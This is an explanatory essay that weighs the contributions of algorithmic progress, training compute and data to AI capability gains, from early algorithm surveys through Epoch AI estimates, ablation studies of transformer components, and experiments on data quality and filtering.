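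Later surveys have confirmed that rates of improvement vary widely around the average. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) drew on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, about half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all. The rest usually improved at least as fast as Moore's law, at least on problems of moderate size.

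Erdil and Besiroglu also describe more careful tests of two of Grace's fields. One team ran old planning software on new computers and new software on old computers. Over about two decades, hardware became 20 times faster, while algorithms became 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed integer programs. By the logarithmic method, algorithms account for 42 percent of the improvement on linear programs and 57 percent on mixed integer programs. A 2022 study of chess, Sutton's first example, found that hardware had mattered about twice as much as software, which puts software's share at about a third.

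Shortly before Grace's report came out, the economist Robin Hanson asked in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* why algorithms should improve about as fast as hardware. A few huge companies make chips, while many small groups develop algorithms, so there is no obvious reason for the two rates to match.

Hanson considered four explanations. Digital technologies might simply improve quickly, better programming tools might help both fields, or better algorithms might drive the progress in chips. He favoured the fourth, that researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms and need faster hardware to try them out. Backpropagation fits another possibility he added later, that people already know of better algorithms that are only worth using on large machines.

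If Hanson is right, insight and hardware aren't independent, and some of the progress these studies credit to algorithms depended on hardware. He predicted that algorithms would improve more slowly whenever hardware did, and concluded that governments should fund hardware research first. Sherry and Thompson's results count against the simplest version of this theory, since faster computers were available for every type of problem, yet half of the algorithm families hardly improved. But some of those algorithms may already have been close to the best possible.

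### The growth of training compute after 2012

Grace's report appeared just as deep learning was taking off. The turning point was AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 far outperformed earlier programs at recognising photographs. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold in about five years after AlexNet, doubling every 3.4 months. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

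OpenAI calculated most of these figures by multiplying the number of operations needed for each training example by the number of examples. For the rest, it multiplied the speed of the chips by the training time and assumed that the chips did useful work at about a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave results within 10 percent of each other. Better chips accounted for some of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and paying for them.

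Some of the most important ideas of the period took very little compute. OpenAI estimates that the transformer introduced in a 2017 paper took about 15 times as much compute to train as AlexNet, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo from the same year, took about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet.

A later study of more systems found that training compute had grown more slowly than the 3.4-month doubling time implied. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 milestone systems, compared with 15 in the original analysis. It found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months from then until 2022. A few very large models from big companies appeared from late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. They used about a hundred times more compute than ordinary models, but their compute doubled only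 about every 10 months.

OpenAI's earlier result came from drawing one line through both groups, which made the jump from ordinary models to very large ones look like faster growth. Sevilla and colleagues still had little evidence for a separate group when they wrote, and they weren't confident that the distinction was real. But growth at the top had clearly slowed. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

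In 2022, CSET researchers argued that training compute couldn't keep growing as fast as it had in the previous decade, because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models were hard to spread across many processors. They were right that a doubling every 3.4 months was unsustainable, but the compute used in the largest training runs still grew more than a hundredfold between early 2022 and 2025.

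### The 44-fold fall

The compute figures show how much more calculation researchers used, but not how much more they achieved with each calculation. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured this by keeping the result fixed. They trained open-source versions of well-known image recognition networks until each was as accurate as AlexNet, whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of test pictures.

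By 2019, a network called EfficientNet could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, while Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. EfficientNet went through the training pictures 22 times less often than AlexNet, and each pass took half as much computation.

Hernandez and Brown credit five main improvements:

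- networks with fewer connections
- a method of standardising the numbers that pass between layers
- shortcuts that let signals skip layers
- automated searches for better designs
- better choices of network size

These are all general methods rather than knowledge about photographs, so the 44-fold gain is evidence that insight matters and also fits the Bitter Lesson.

The number depends heavily on training details and on the task. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Slightly changing how quickly the newer networks adjusted their parameters during training often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Progress was also much faster in translation, where the transformer beat a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

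The method also leaves out the first appearance of an ability. AlexNet could do something no earlier program could, but the measurement starts with AlexNet, so it excludes the ideas that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown suspected that such breakthroughs accounted for more progress than the later savings. They guessed, for example, that simply enlarging an earlier game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute.

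They then combined their result with the growth of training compute. The efficiency gain up to 2018 was 25-fold, and 25 times 300,000 gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Logarithms show how much each source contributed:

| Source of growth, 2012–2018 | Increase | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips improving at the pace of Moore's law | 7× | 12% |
| More spending and more chips working together | 43,000× | 67% |
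| Better algorithms | 25× | 20% |

The answer depends on whether hardware means better chips or total compute. Algorithms contributed more than the improvement in chips, but much less than the total growth in compute, because companies were also spending much more on it. If training compute doubled every six months, as a later estimate suggests, rather than every 3.4 months, it grew about 4,000-fold in six years, and the share from algorithms rises to 28 percent.

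### How the choice of test changes the answer

Hernandez and Brown measured progress towards a single level of accuracy, but the efficiency gain can depend on the level chosen. Suppose an old method needs 1 unit of compute to reach 60 percent accuracy and a new method needs half a unit. The new method is twice as efficient at that level. But if the old method needs 1,000 units to reach 80 percent and the new one needs 20, the new method is 50 times as efficient there. If only the new method can reach 90 percent, the efficiency gain is infinite, because no amount of compute makes up for the insight the old method lacks.

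Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how much this matters for image recognition. They estimated how quickly the compute needed for different levels of accuracy had fallen, this time counting only a network's first guess. The last column converts their halving times into yearly gains:

| Accuracy to reach | Time for the compute needed to halve | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
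| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The halving time is more than ten times shorter at 88 percent accuracy than at 60 percent. AlexNet's accuracy on this measure was about 63 percent, and the best networks without extra training data reached about 87 percent. Progress in algorithms therefore appears moderate if the target is near AlexNet's level, but algorithms appear to explain almost everything if it is near the record.

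But nearly all of the difference comes from the last step. Between 60 and 80 percent, the choice of accuracy level hardly matters. Hernandez and Brown had found the same when they repeated their measurement at the level of ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, and got a halving time of 17 months instead of 16. The figure of 250,000 a year doesn't mean much as a rate of progress, because it mostly reflects that the older methods could barely reach that accuracy.

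### Dividing the credit for image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a single target by fitting a formula to a dataset of 124 image recognition models:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Accuracy is therefore a product of factors that each have a ceiling, much like the product of probabilities in the Chinchilla law. C and D can rise with the year of publication as well as with the actual amount of compute or data. The rise with publication year measures improvement in algorithms.

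Because of the ceilings, logarithms no longer divide the credit neatly, and the result again depends on which improvement comes first. The two researchers solved this with Shapley values, a method from game theory. They worked out the contribution of each factor in all six possible orders and took the average. These are some of the results:

| Models compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
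| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet to ViT-e, a very large vision transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, two later convolutional networks | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI, the research group that published the study, attributes about 45 percent of the overall progress to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to data. Algorithms mattered most in the early years, and compute and data mattered more later. Better algorithms reduced the need for compute much more than the need for data.

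The study found that better algorithms halved the compute needed about every nine months, faster than the 16 months in the earlier study. Part of the difference may come from the modern copy of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained, which probably started from better initial parameters than the original and so made later progress look smaller. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so the two results are compatible. At the nine-month rate, algorithms would have improved efficiency about 250-fold in six years. Training compute doubled every six months, so algorithms would account for 40 percent of the growth in effective compute, twice their share in the original calculation.

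These percentages may be inaccurate. The formula assumes that algorithms improved at a steady pace, because the dataset was too small to show whether that pace changed. It also attributes any improvement over time to algorithms unless compute or data explains it. If the labs with the most compute also had the best methods in a given year, the formula will attribute some of those methods' gains to compute.

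Data's share may be small mainly because many image recognition researchers trained on the same 1.28 million pictures so that they could compare their results. A factor that doesn't change can't explain any improvement. In the comparisons where the training set did grow, data accounted for 12 to 28 percent. Researchers have since applied similar methods to language models, which are a better test because their training text has grown along with their compute.

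## How fast is each factor growing now, and how much of progress does each explain?

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026, last updated 5 November). The 90 percent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. Researchers know much less about the growth of data and software. Their estimates for software differ so much that either insight or compute could be the main source of progress, depending on the estimate used.

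### Compute

Labs get more compute when calculation becomes cheaper and when they spend more. On the dashboard, training costs grow 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year. Their product is 5.2× a year, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper calculation accounts for about a quarter of that growth and extra spending for the rest. The split is approximate because the performance-per-dollar figure covers only the years since 2023.

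Spending has accelerated. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4× a year from 2016. Labs' total compute budgets, which also cover research and serving users, are growing about as fast as training costs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×.

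The performance per dollar of AI chips has improved in jumps. Epoch AI found that it rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Performance per dollar also depends on the buyer. In late 2025, Google got about 2.5 times as much from its TPU v6e chips as Nvidia's customers got from the GB300, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners directly and avoids Nvidia's profit margin.

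Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a large training run has grown 1.69× a year, the training time 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. More chips therefore account for about 40 percent of the growth in training compute, longer training for a third and faster chips for the rest.

Training time can't keep growing for long. During a very long run, better chips and methods become available, and a rival who starts later can use them. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that the largest runs will reach this limit around 2027. Training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, so without that growth the fivefold yearly increase in compute would fall to about 3.6×. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected a similar slowdown, to about 3.5×.

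The supply of chips sets another limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing about 6× in 2023. If the largest training runs keep growing faster than this, they will need a growing share of the world's chips.

The fivefold figure is also a long-run average. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho observed that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

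### Data

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that training datasets were growing about 2.5× a year. Training compute already includes this growth, so if compute grows fivefold and text grows 2.5-fold, model size only doubles. On a logarithmic scale, about 57 percent of the growth in compute then goes into training on more text.

A lab that followed the Chinchilla advice would increase both model size and text by about 2.2× a year. Text has grown slightly faster than model size, as one would expect if labs train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. But the two growth rates come from different sets of models, so a difference this small may not mean anything.

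The 2.5× figure measures only the amount of data. Gains from better data, including better mathematics and coding tasks for reinforcement learning, count as software progress, so most published estimates don't report a separate share for data.

### Following the compute needed for a fixed capability

One way to measure software progress is to choose a level of capability and track the least training compute anyone has used to reach it, as Hernandez and Brown did for image recognition.

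Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the method to language models released between 2023 and 2025. He measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them to estimate how quickly the compute requirement fell.

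The lines disagreed widely. For a score of 20, eight models released over more than two years gave a fall of 8.6× a year. For a score of 45, six models released within seven months gave about 30,000×. For a score of 50, only two models, released five weeks apart, gave 2.1×. The median was 16×, which is a better guide than Scher's weighted average of about 60× because the extreme results pull the average up. After considering other evidence, he guessed that the next year's rate would be about 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

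A commenter objected that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost anything released later would look efficient. When Scher repeated the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter accepted that the two models weren't responsible for the result, but still thought a method with such scattered results was unreliable.

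Scher measured how quickly developers match a capability that another developer has already reached. Catching up may be easier than getting there first, because developers know the goal is achievable and can train a small model on a stronger model's outputs. His estimate is therefore more useful for predicting how soon a capability will become cheap than for explaining how the best systems improve.

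A related method tracks the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* fell about 5× to 10× a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and competition between companies. The team tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models and adjusting for falling hardware prices, which left about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with a 2025 guess of about 4× from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but he was estimating progress in training, while Gundlach's team measured the cost of using a model.

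### Fitting a statistical model

The other method uses a formula that relates capability to compute and release date, where software progress is the improvement over time that compute doesn't explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this by adding software progress to the Chinchilla law. They found that for models released between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also got a factor of about 3 from a statistical model.

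Compute and software have both grown steadily, so their effects are hard to separate with a formula. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to solve this by measuring the effect of compute within each of the three Llama families they studied. Ten times the compute raised a model's capability score by an average of 0.39.

The team then looked at the most capable models over time and subtracted the improvement that their extra compute should have produced. The remaining improvement was about 0.30 a year. Since 0.39 corresponds to a factor of ten, 0.30 corresponds to about 0.77 of an order of magnitude:

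10^(0.30 / 0.39) ≈ 6

Better software was therefore worth about six times more compute each year.

The estimate of software progress depends heavily on which Llama family is used. The first two families give 5× and 4× a year. Extra compute helped less in the third, Llama 3.1, so software must account for more of the overall improvement, and the estimate rises to 20×. The researchers were suspicious of this result but had no strong reason to discard it. When they tracked the models with the most efficient software at each date, rather than the most capable models, they got 9×.

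### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Comparing two models gives a rough check. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025. According to Epoch AI, both took about the same compute to train, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU.

GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion. gpt-oss-20b therefore needs about a fiftieth of the calculation per token, so the same compute can process about fifty times as much text.

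Epoch AI estimated that software improved by about 2× to 5× a year, based on how MMLU scores rose with training compute in earlier GPT models. Over five years, this compounds to about 30-fold to 3,000-fold. The comparison with gpt-oss-20b isn't entirely fair, because that model reasons before it answers, so part of its score comes from compute used while answering. It may also have learned from a larger model's outputs.

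*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (Lifland, 2025) makes a similar comparison over a shorter period. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, outperformed the original GPT-4 from March 2023 with about a sixth of the training compute. That implies that training compute efficiency grew by at least 2.8× a year.

### The estimates together

In his essay, Anson Ho collected the main estimates and gave a best guess of 10× a year, including post-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate, a rate of about 2.5× that combines four earlier figures. Tadepalli gave the most weight to the efficiency of running models because he wanted to know how much research AI systems could do with a fixed number of chips.

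| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model using Llama families | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| The same team | Ordinary regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| The same team | Fixed capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |
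| Scher, 2025 | Fixed capability, plus judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho), February 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Combination of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

The central estimates differ by a factor of eight, but a rate of about 7× falls within every range. The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text after pre-training. Most of the higher estimates use benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training.

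### Dividing the credit

Suppose that training compute grows 5× a year and software efficiency grows 3×. Effective compute then grows 15× a year. Logarithms give software's share of that growth:

log 3 / (log 3 + log 5) = 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.70) ≈ 41%

If software efficiency grows 10× a year instead, its share is 1 / (1 + 0.70), or about 59 percent. The two factors contribute equally if software efficiency grows 5× a year, the same rate as compute. The next table shows how the shares vary across the published estimates. It also splits compute growth into better chips, at 1.49× a year, and everything else, which is mostly extra spending.

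| Software gain per year | Software | Better chips | More spending, including longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 30% | 17% | 53% |
| 3× | 41% | 15% | 45% |
| 5× | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| 10× | 59% | 10% | 31% |
| 50× | 71% | 7% | 22% |

The evidence doesn't settle whether insight or compute contributes more, but software has contributed more than improvements in chips, even at the lowest rate in the table. Compute can contribute as much as software mainly because companies keep spending more on it.

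The balance would also change if compute grew more slowly. Greenblatt thought software was improving about 4.5× a year and expected compute to grow 3.5×, so software would account for about 55 percent of progress. Lifland also got 55 percent, using estimates of 6.3× for software and 4.5× for compute. Both made their estimates in May 2025 and relied heavily on judgement.

Other methods give different shares. Lifland reports that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in their 2024 study, attributed only 5 to 40 percent of progress to software when they averaged over the different orders in which improvements could occur, as the image recognition study had done. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and colleagues attribute 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software.

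The capability scale from Ho, Denain and colleagues provides another check on software's share of progress, without requiring a figure for compute growth. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year on this scale, and software alone would have produced about 0.30 of that, or 54 percent. But the team's range for the software gain is 0.1 to 0.5 a year, so the share could be anywhere from under 20 percent to about 90 percent.

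Software has probably mattered more since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. On Epoch AI's capability index, which uses a rescaled version of the same method, the best models have since improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up to match, so the faster progress probably came from the new training methods and the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer. An estimate that divides progress only between training compute and software will often count the effect of this extra compute as software.

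### Differences between labs

These calculations assume that every lab had the same software methods at the same time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this assumption in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide differences in benchmark scores among training compute, release period and developer, and attributed the rest to the individual model.

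Developers differed widely in how efficiently their models used compute. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly 9 to 13 times, but they are too imprecise to rule out no advantage. Models from the same developer also varied. After adjusting for release period, the study found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of the range.

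Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods of the study, or about 3.5× a year. This fits the lower estimates in the table. But in the regression, the whole gain comes between the first and second periods, so the yearly average hides very uneven progress.

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, which would give insight a much smaller role than most of the estimates above. This figure comes from the scores of two models, Llama 2 70B from July 2023 and GPT-4.5 from February 2025. By the study's estimate, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. At Epoch AI's rate of 5× a year, compute would have grown only about 13-fold in that time.

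The comparison has two problems. First, Llama 2 wasn't the best model of its time. GPT-4 came out four months earlier, was more capable, and took about 25 times as much compute to train. Second, the training compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is an outside guess. That is eight times the compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. If the guess is too high, the regression will overstate how much compute contributes and make GPT-4.5 look inefficient. The study does find GPT-4.5 inefficient for an OpenAI model.

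Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside guesses and still found that compute was the main source of gains at the frontier. That version leaves out many of the largest private models, so it is weak evidence about the leading labs. The evidence about small models is stronger. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell about 50-fold, so more compute can't explain the improvement in those models.

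### Why the estimates are so uncertain

The basic problem is a lack of data. Each of Scher's lines is based on only two to eight models, and comparing just two models can give an absurd result. Anson Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took about a fifth of the compute to train. If software improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

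Many companies don't publish how much compute their models use, so researchers have to estimate it or leave those models out. Leaving models out can distort the trend. For example, Scher excluded OpenAI's o1 because he had no good estimate of its compute, though it reached Grok 3's level of capability first and may have used less compute. This made Grok 3 the starting point for that level, which may have made the later fall in compute look steeper than it was.

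The assumption that labs are equally efficient is another serious weakness. As in the image recognition study, a formula may attribute gains to compute that came from the largest labs' better methods. If efficient labs enter the dataset later than inefficient ones, the difference between them may look like progress. Parker Whitfill argued that such errors could mean the 2024 study's growth rate was up to nine times too high. Ho, who led that study, called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

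None of the estimates fully captures post-training. The 2024 study excluded it, and the later ones include only part of it because companies publish little about how much compute it uses. The missing gains could be large. Ho and a colleague estimated that the gain from the first reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using about ten times more training compute. That was a single jump, so it doesn't show how quickly post-training improves from year to year.

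Benchmarks may bias the estimates in the other direction. Developers can tune their models to do well on popular tests, and test questions can end up in training data. Newer models would then show larger efficiency gains on benchmarks than on other work. Ho reduces his estimate only slightly for this, because improvements on benchmarks carry over to other tasks to some extent, but he doesn't know how to measure the effect precisely.

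## Is the measured gain from insight really new algorithms, better data or more scale?

Estimates of software progress include every gain that extra training compute doesn't explain. Those gains can come from new methods, better training data, and old methods that work better at a larger scale, so an estimate of 3× or 10× a year doesn't mean that researchers are inventing better algorithms at that rate. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient over that time, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

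### Removing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first published in November 2025, Hans Gundlach and his colleagues ran experiments to find the source of the gains. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

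| Modern choice | Older choice | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising the numbers before each layer (pre-RMSNorm) | Standardising them after each layer | 1.87× |
| An optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter (AdamW) | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU, an earlier function | 1.17× |
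| Newer schedules for shrinking the training steps | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their gains overlap. The team reversed four changes together to recreate something close to the original 2017 transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The researchers compare measuring each change separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Multiplying the published gains of separate techniques risks the same mistake.

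Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, Gundlach's team could explain a factor of less than 10 with its own experiments and a further factor of less than 10 with other people's results, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, was a leading design for language before 2017. It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. Gundlach's team trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A November 2026 revision of the paper changed these figures to 7.9 and 29.

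The revised paper fits a curve to each design, where L is the loss and C is the training compute:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, because its exponent is larger (0.093 versus 0.067). To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two, which is proportional to C^0.39 and so grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in C.

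The gain from the corrected Chinchilla advice on model size and data also grows with scale. By the team's formula, it was about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and 7× at 10^23 FLOP. These figures are rough because the formula uses the original Chinchilla constants, which fit badly.

Summaries of the paper give different totals because they use different versions and different end dates. These are the numbers that belong together:

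| Version | Period | Total gain | LSTM to transformer, and Chinchilla correction | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2012–2023 | 6,930× | 2,700× together | 89% |
| Earlier | 2017–2025 | 21,400× | 846× and almost 10× | 91% |
| Revised, November 2026 | 2012–2023 | 3,360× | 352× and 3.7× | 88% |

Each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the gain. In every row, the other innovations together contribute a factor of only about 2.6. The revision barely changes the shares, but it raises the unexplained part of the 22,000× gain that Ho's team found from a factor of about 3 to about 6.5. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many small innovations could all contribute to the unexplained part.

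### How one old idea can look like yearly progress

Suppose researchers adopt the transformer and then invent nothing else, while training compute grows fivefold a year. The fitted curves imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 1.9× a year, so someone who measures progress against the LSTM will conclude that algorithms are improving quickly. On a logarithmic scale, this 1.9× accounts for more than half of the 3× a year that Ho's team estimated.

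The result depends heavily on the model used for comparison. The earlier version of the paper considers a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows 63 percent a year, but relative to an ordinary transformer it stays at 2×.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes concludes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the estimate from Ho's team is mostly an artifact of its method. A commenter objected that the dataset contains models trained with different amounts of compute at similar dates, so it should be possible to use the formula to check whether newer models do better with the same compute. That is possible in principle, but compute and release date rise together too closely to separate their effects reliably, and the team's preferred formula did not allow for gains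 that grow with scale. Ho now thinks that scale-dependent innovations explain an important part of what he measured.

When a gain needs both insight and compute, it isn't obvious which should get the credit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates that the 21,400× gain would have been only 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. If compute rises from 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP while researchers adopt all these innovations, the innovations' share of the growth in effective compute depends on which change comes first. Their share is 23 percent if the innovations come first and 46 percent if the extra compute does. Averaging the two shares, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image recognition, gives about 35 percent.

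All of these totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments behind the earlier figures used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the totals apply to training runs about 100,000 times larger or more. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, the revised total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to the measured result at 10^16 FLOP.

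The LSTM may also have had worse settings than the transformer. The team found that switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but weak evidence of how large that advantage is in the largest models.

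The paper may also understate how many innovations depend on scale. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2×, a figure it takes from other studies. Forethought points to two later studies that found larger gains, which grew with compute, though the two disagree about the size. One estimated 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP.

### How much comes from better data?

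Training compute hardly grew in the year before February 2026, so scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that year's improvement. Epoch AI thinks better data is a more likely cause, and considers an August 2025 essay by the researcher Beren Millidge the best case for it. The essay argues that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Labs have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by AI models and aimed at the tasks they want their models to do well. They also spend a lot on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by the time the essay came out. This spending shows that labs expect better data to help, but it doesn't measure how much the data has helped.

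*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compared the effects of model recipes and training data in small models. The researchers chose one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because losses are hard to compare when the training text differs.

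Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times more compute, while replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo 2, an open model, helped as much as using 3.7 times more. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The gains from better models and better data seem to overlap, as they did in Gundlach's experiments. When the researchers changed both together, efficiency grew 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, whereas independent gains would have multiplied to 44×. The researchers describe the gains as mostly independent because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. That test used only one training run for each combination of model and data, so it doesn't settle whether the gains are independent.

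The results also depend on the choice of test. Training on the Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, led to much worse scores than training on the 2019 text, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The questions were mostly about things that ordinary English web pages cover, so the Pile's variety didn't help. A coding test would probably have ranked the collections differently.

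The experiment may also undervalue the work on models. Many of the changes since 2019 keep very large training runs from failing or let them use memory more efficiently. A small run doesn't need this help, so the changes appear worth little, even though a lab couldn't train its largest models without them.

Byrnes also argues that better data can't explain every estimate, because Ho's team measured loss on standard texts, which better training data improves only slightly. Better data raises benchmark scores much more, especially when developers choose it with similar tasks in mind. Scale-dependent methods therefore better explain the improvements in loss, while data could explain much of the faster gains on benchmarks. But Epoch AI notes that some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude models that learned from synthetic data or from other models.

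### Filtering loses value as compute grows

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether carefully selecting training data still helps when a lab has plenty of compute. They trained models of different sizes on random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on filtered versions of those samples. The strictest filter kept 2.1 percent of a sample of about 670 million tokens.

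The smallest model did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample once they had trained on it enough times. A large model can apparently learn from the useful parts of bad pages without the rest doing much harm.

The researchers then added documents in which they had shuffled all the words. With enough training, a model of 330 million parameters usually did better with these documents than without them. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so a model can learn that the two are connected.

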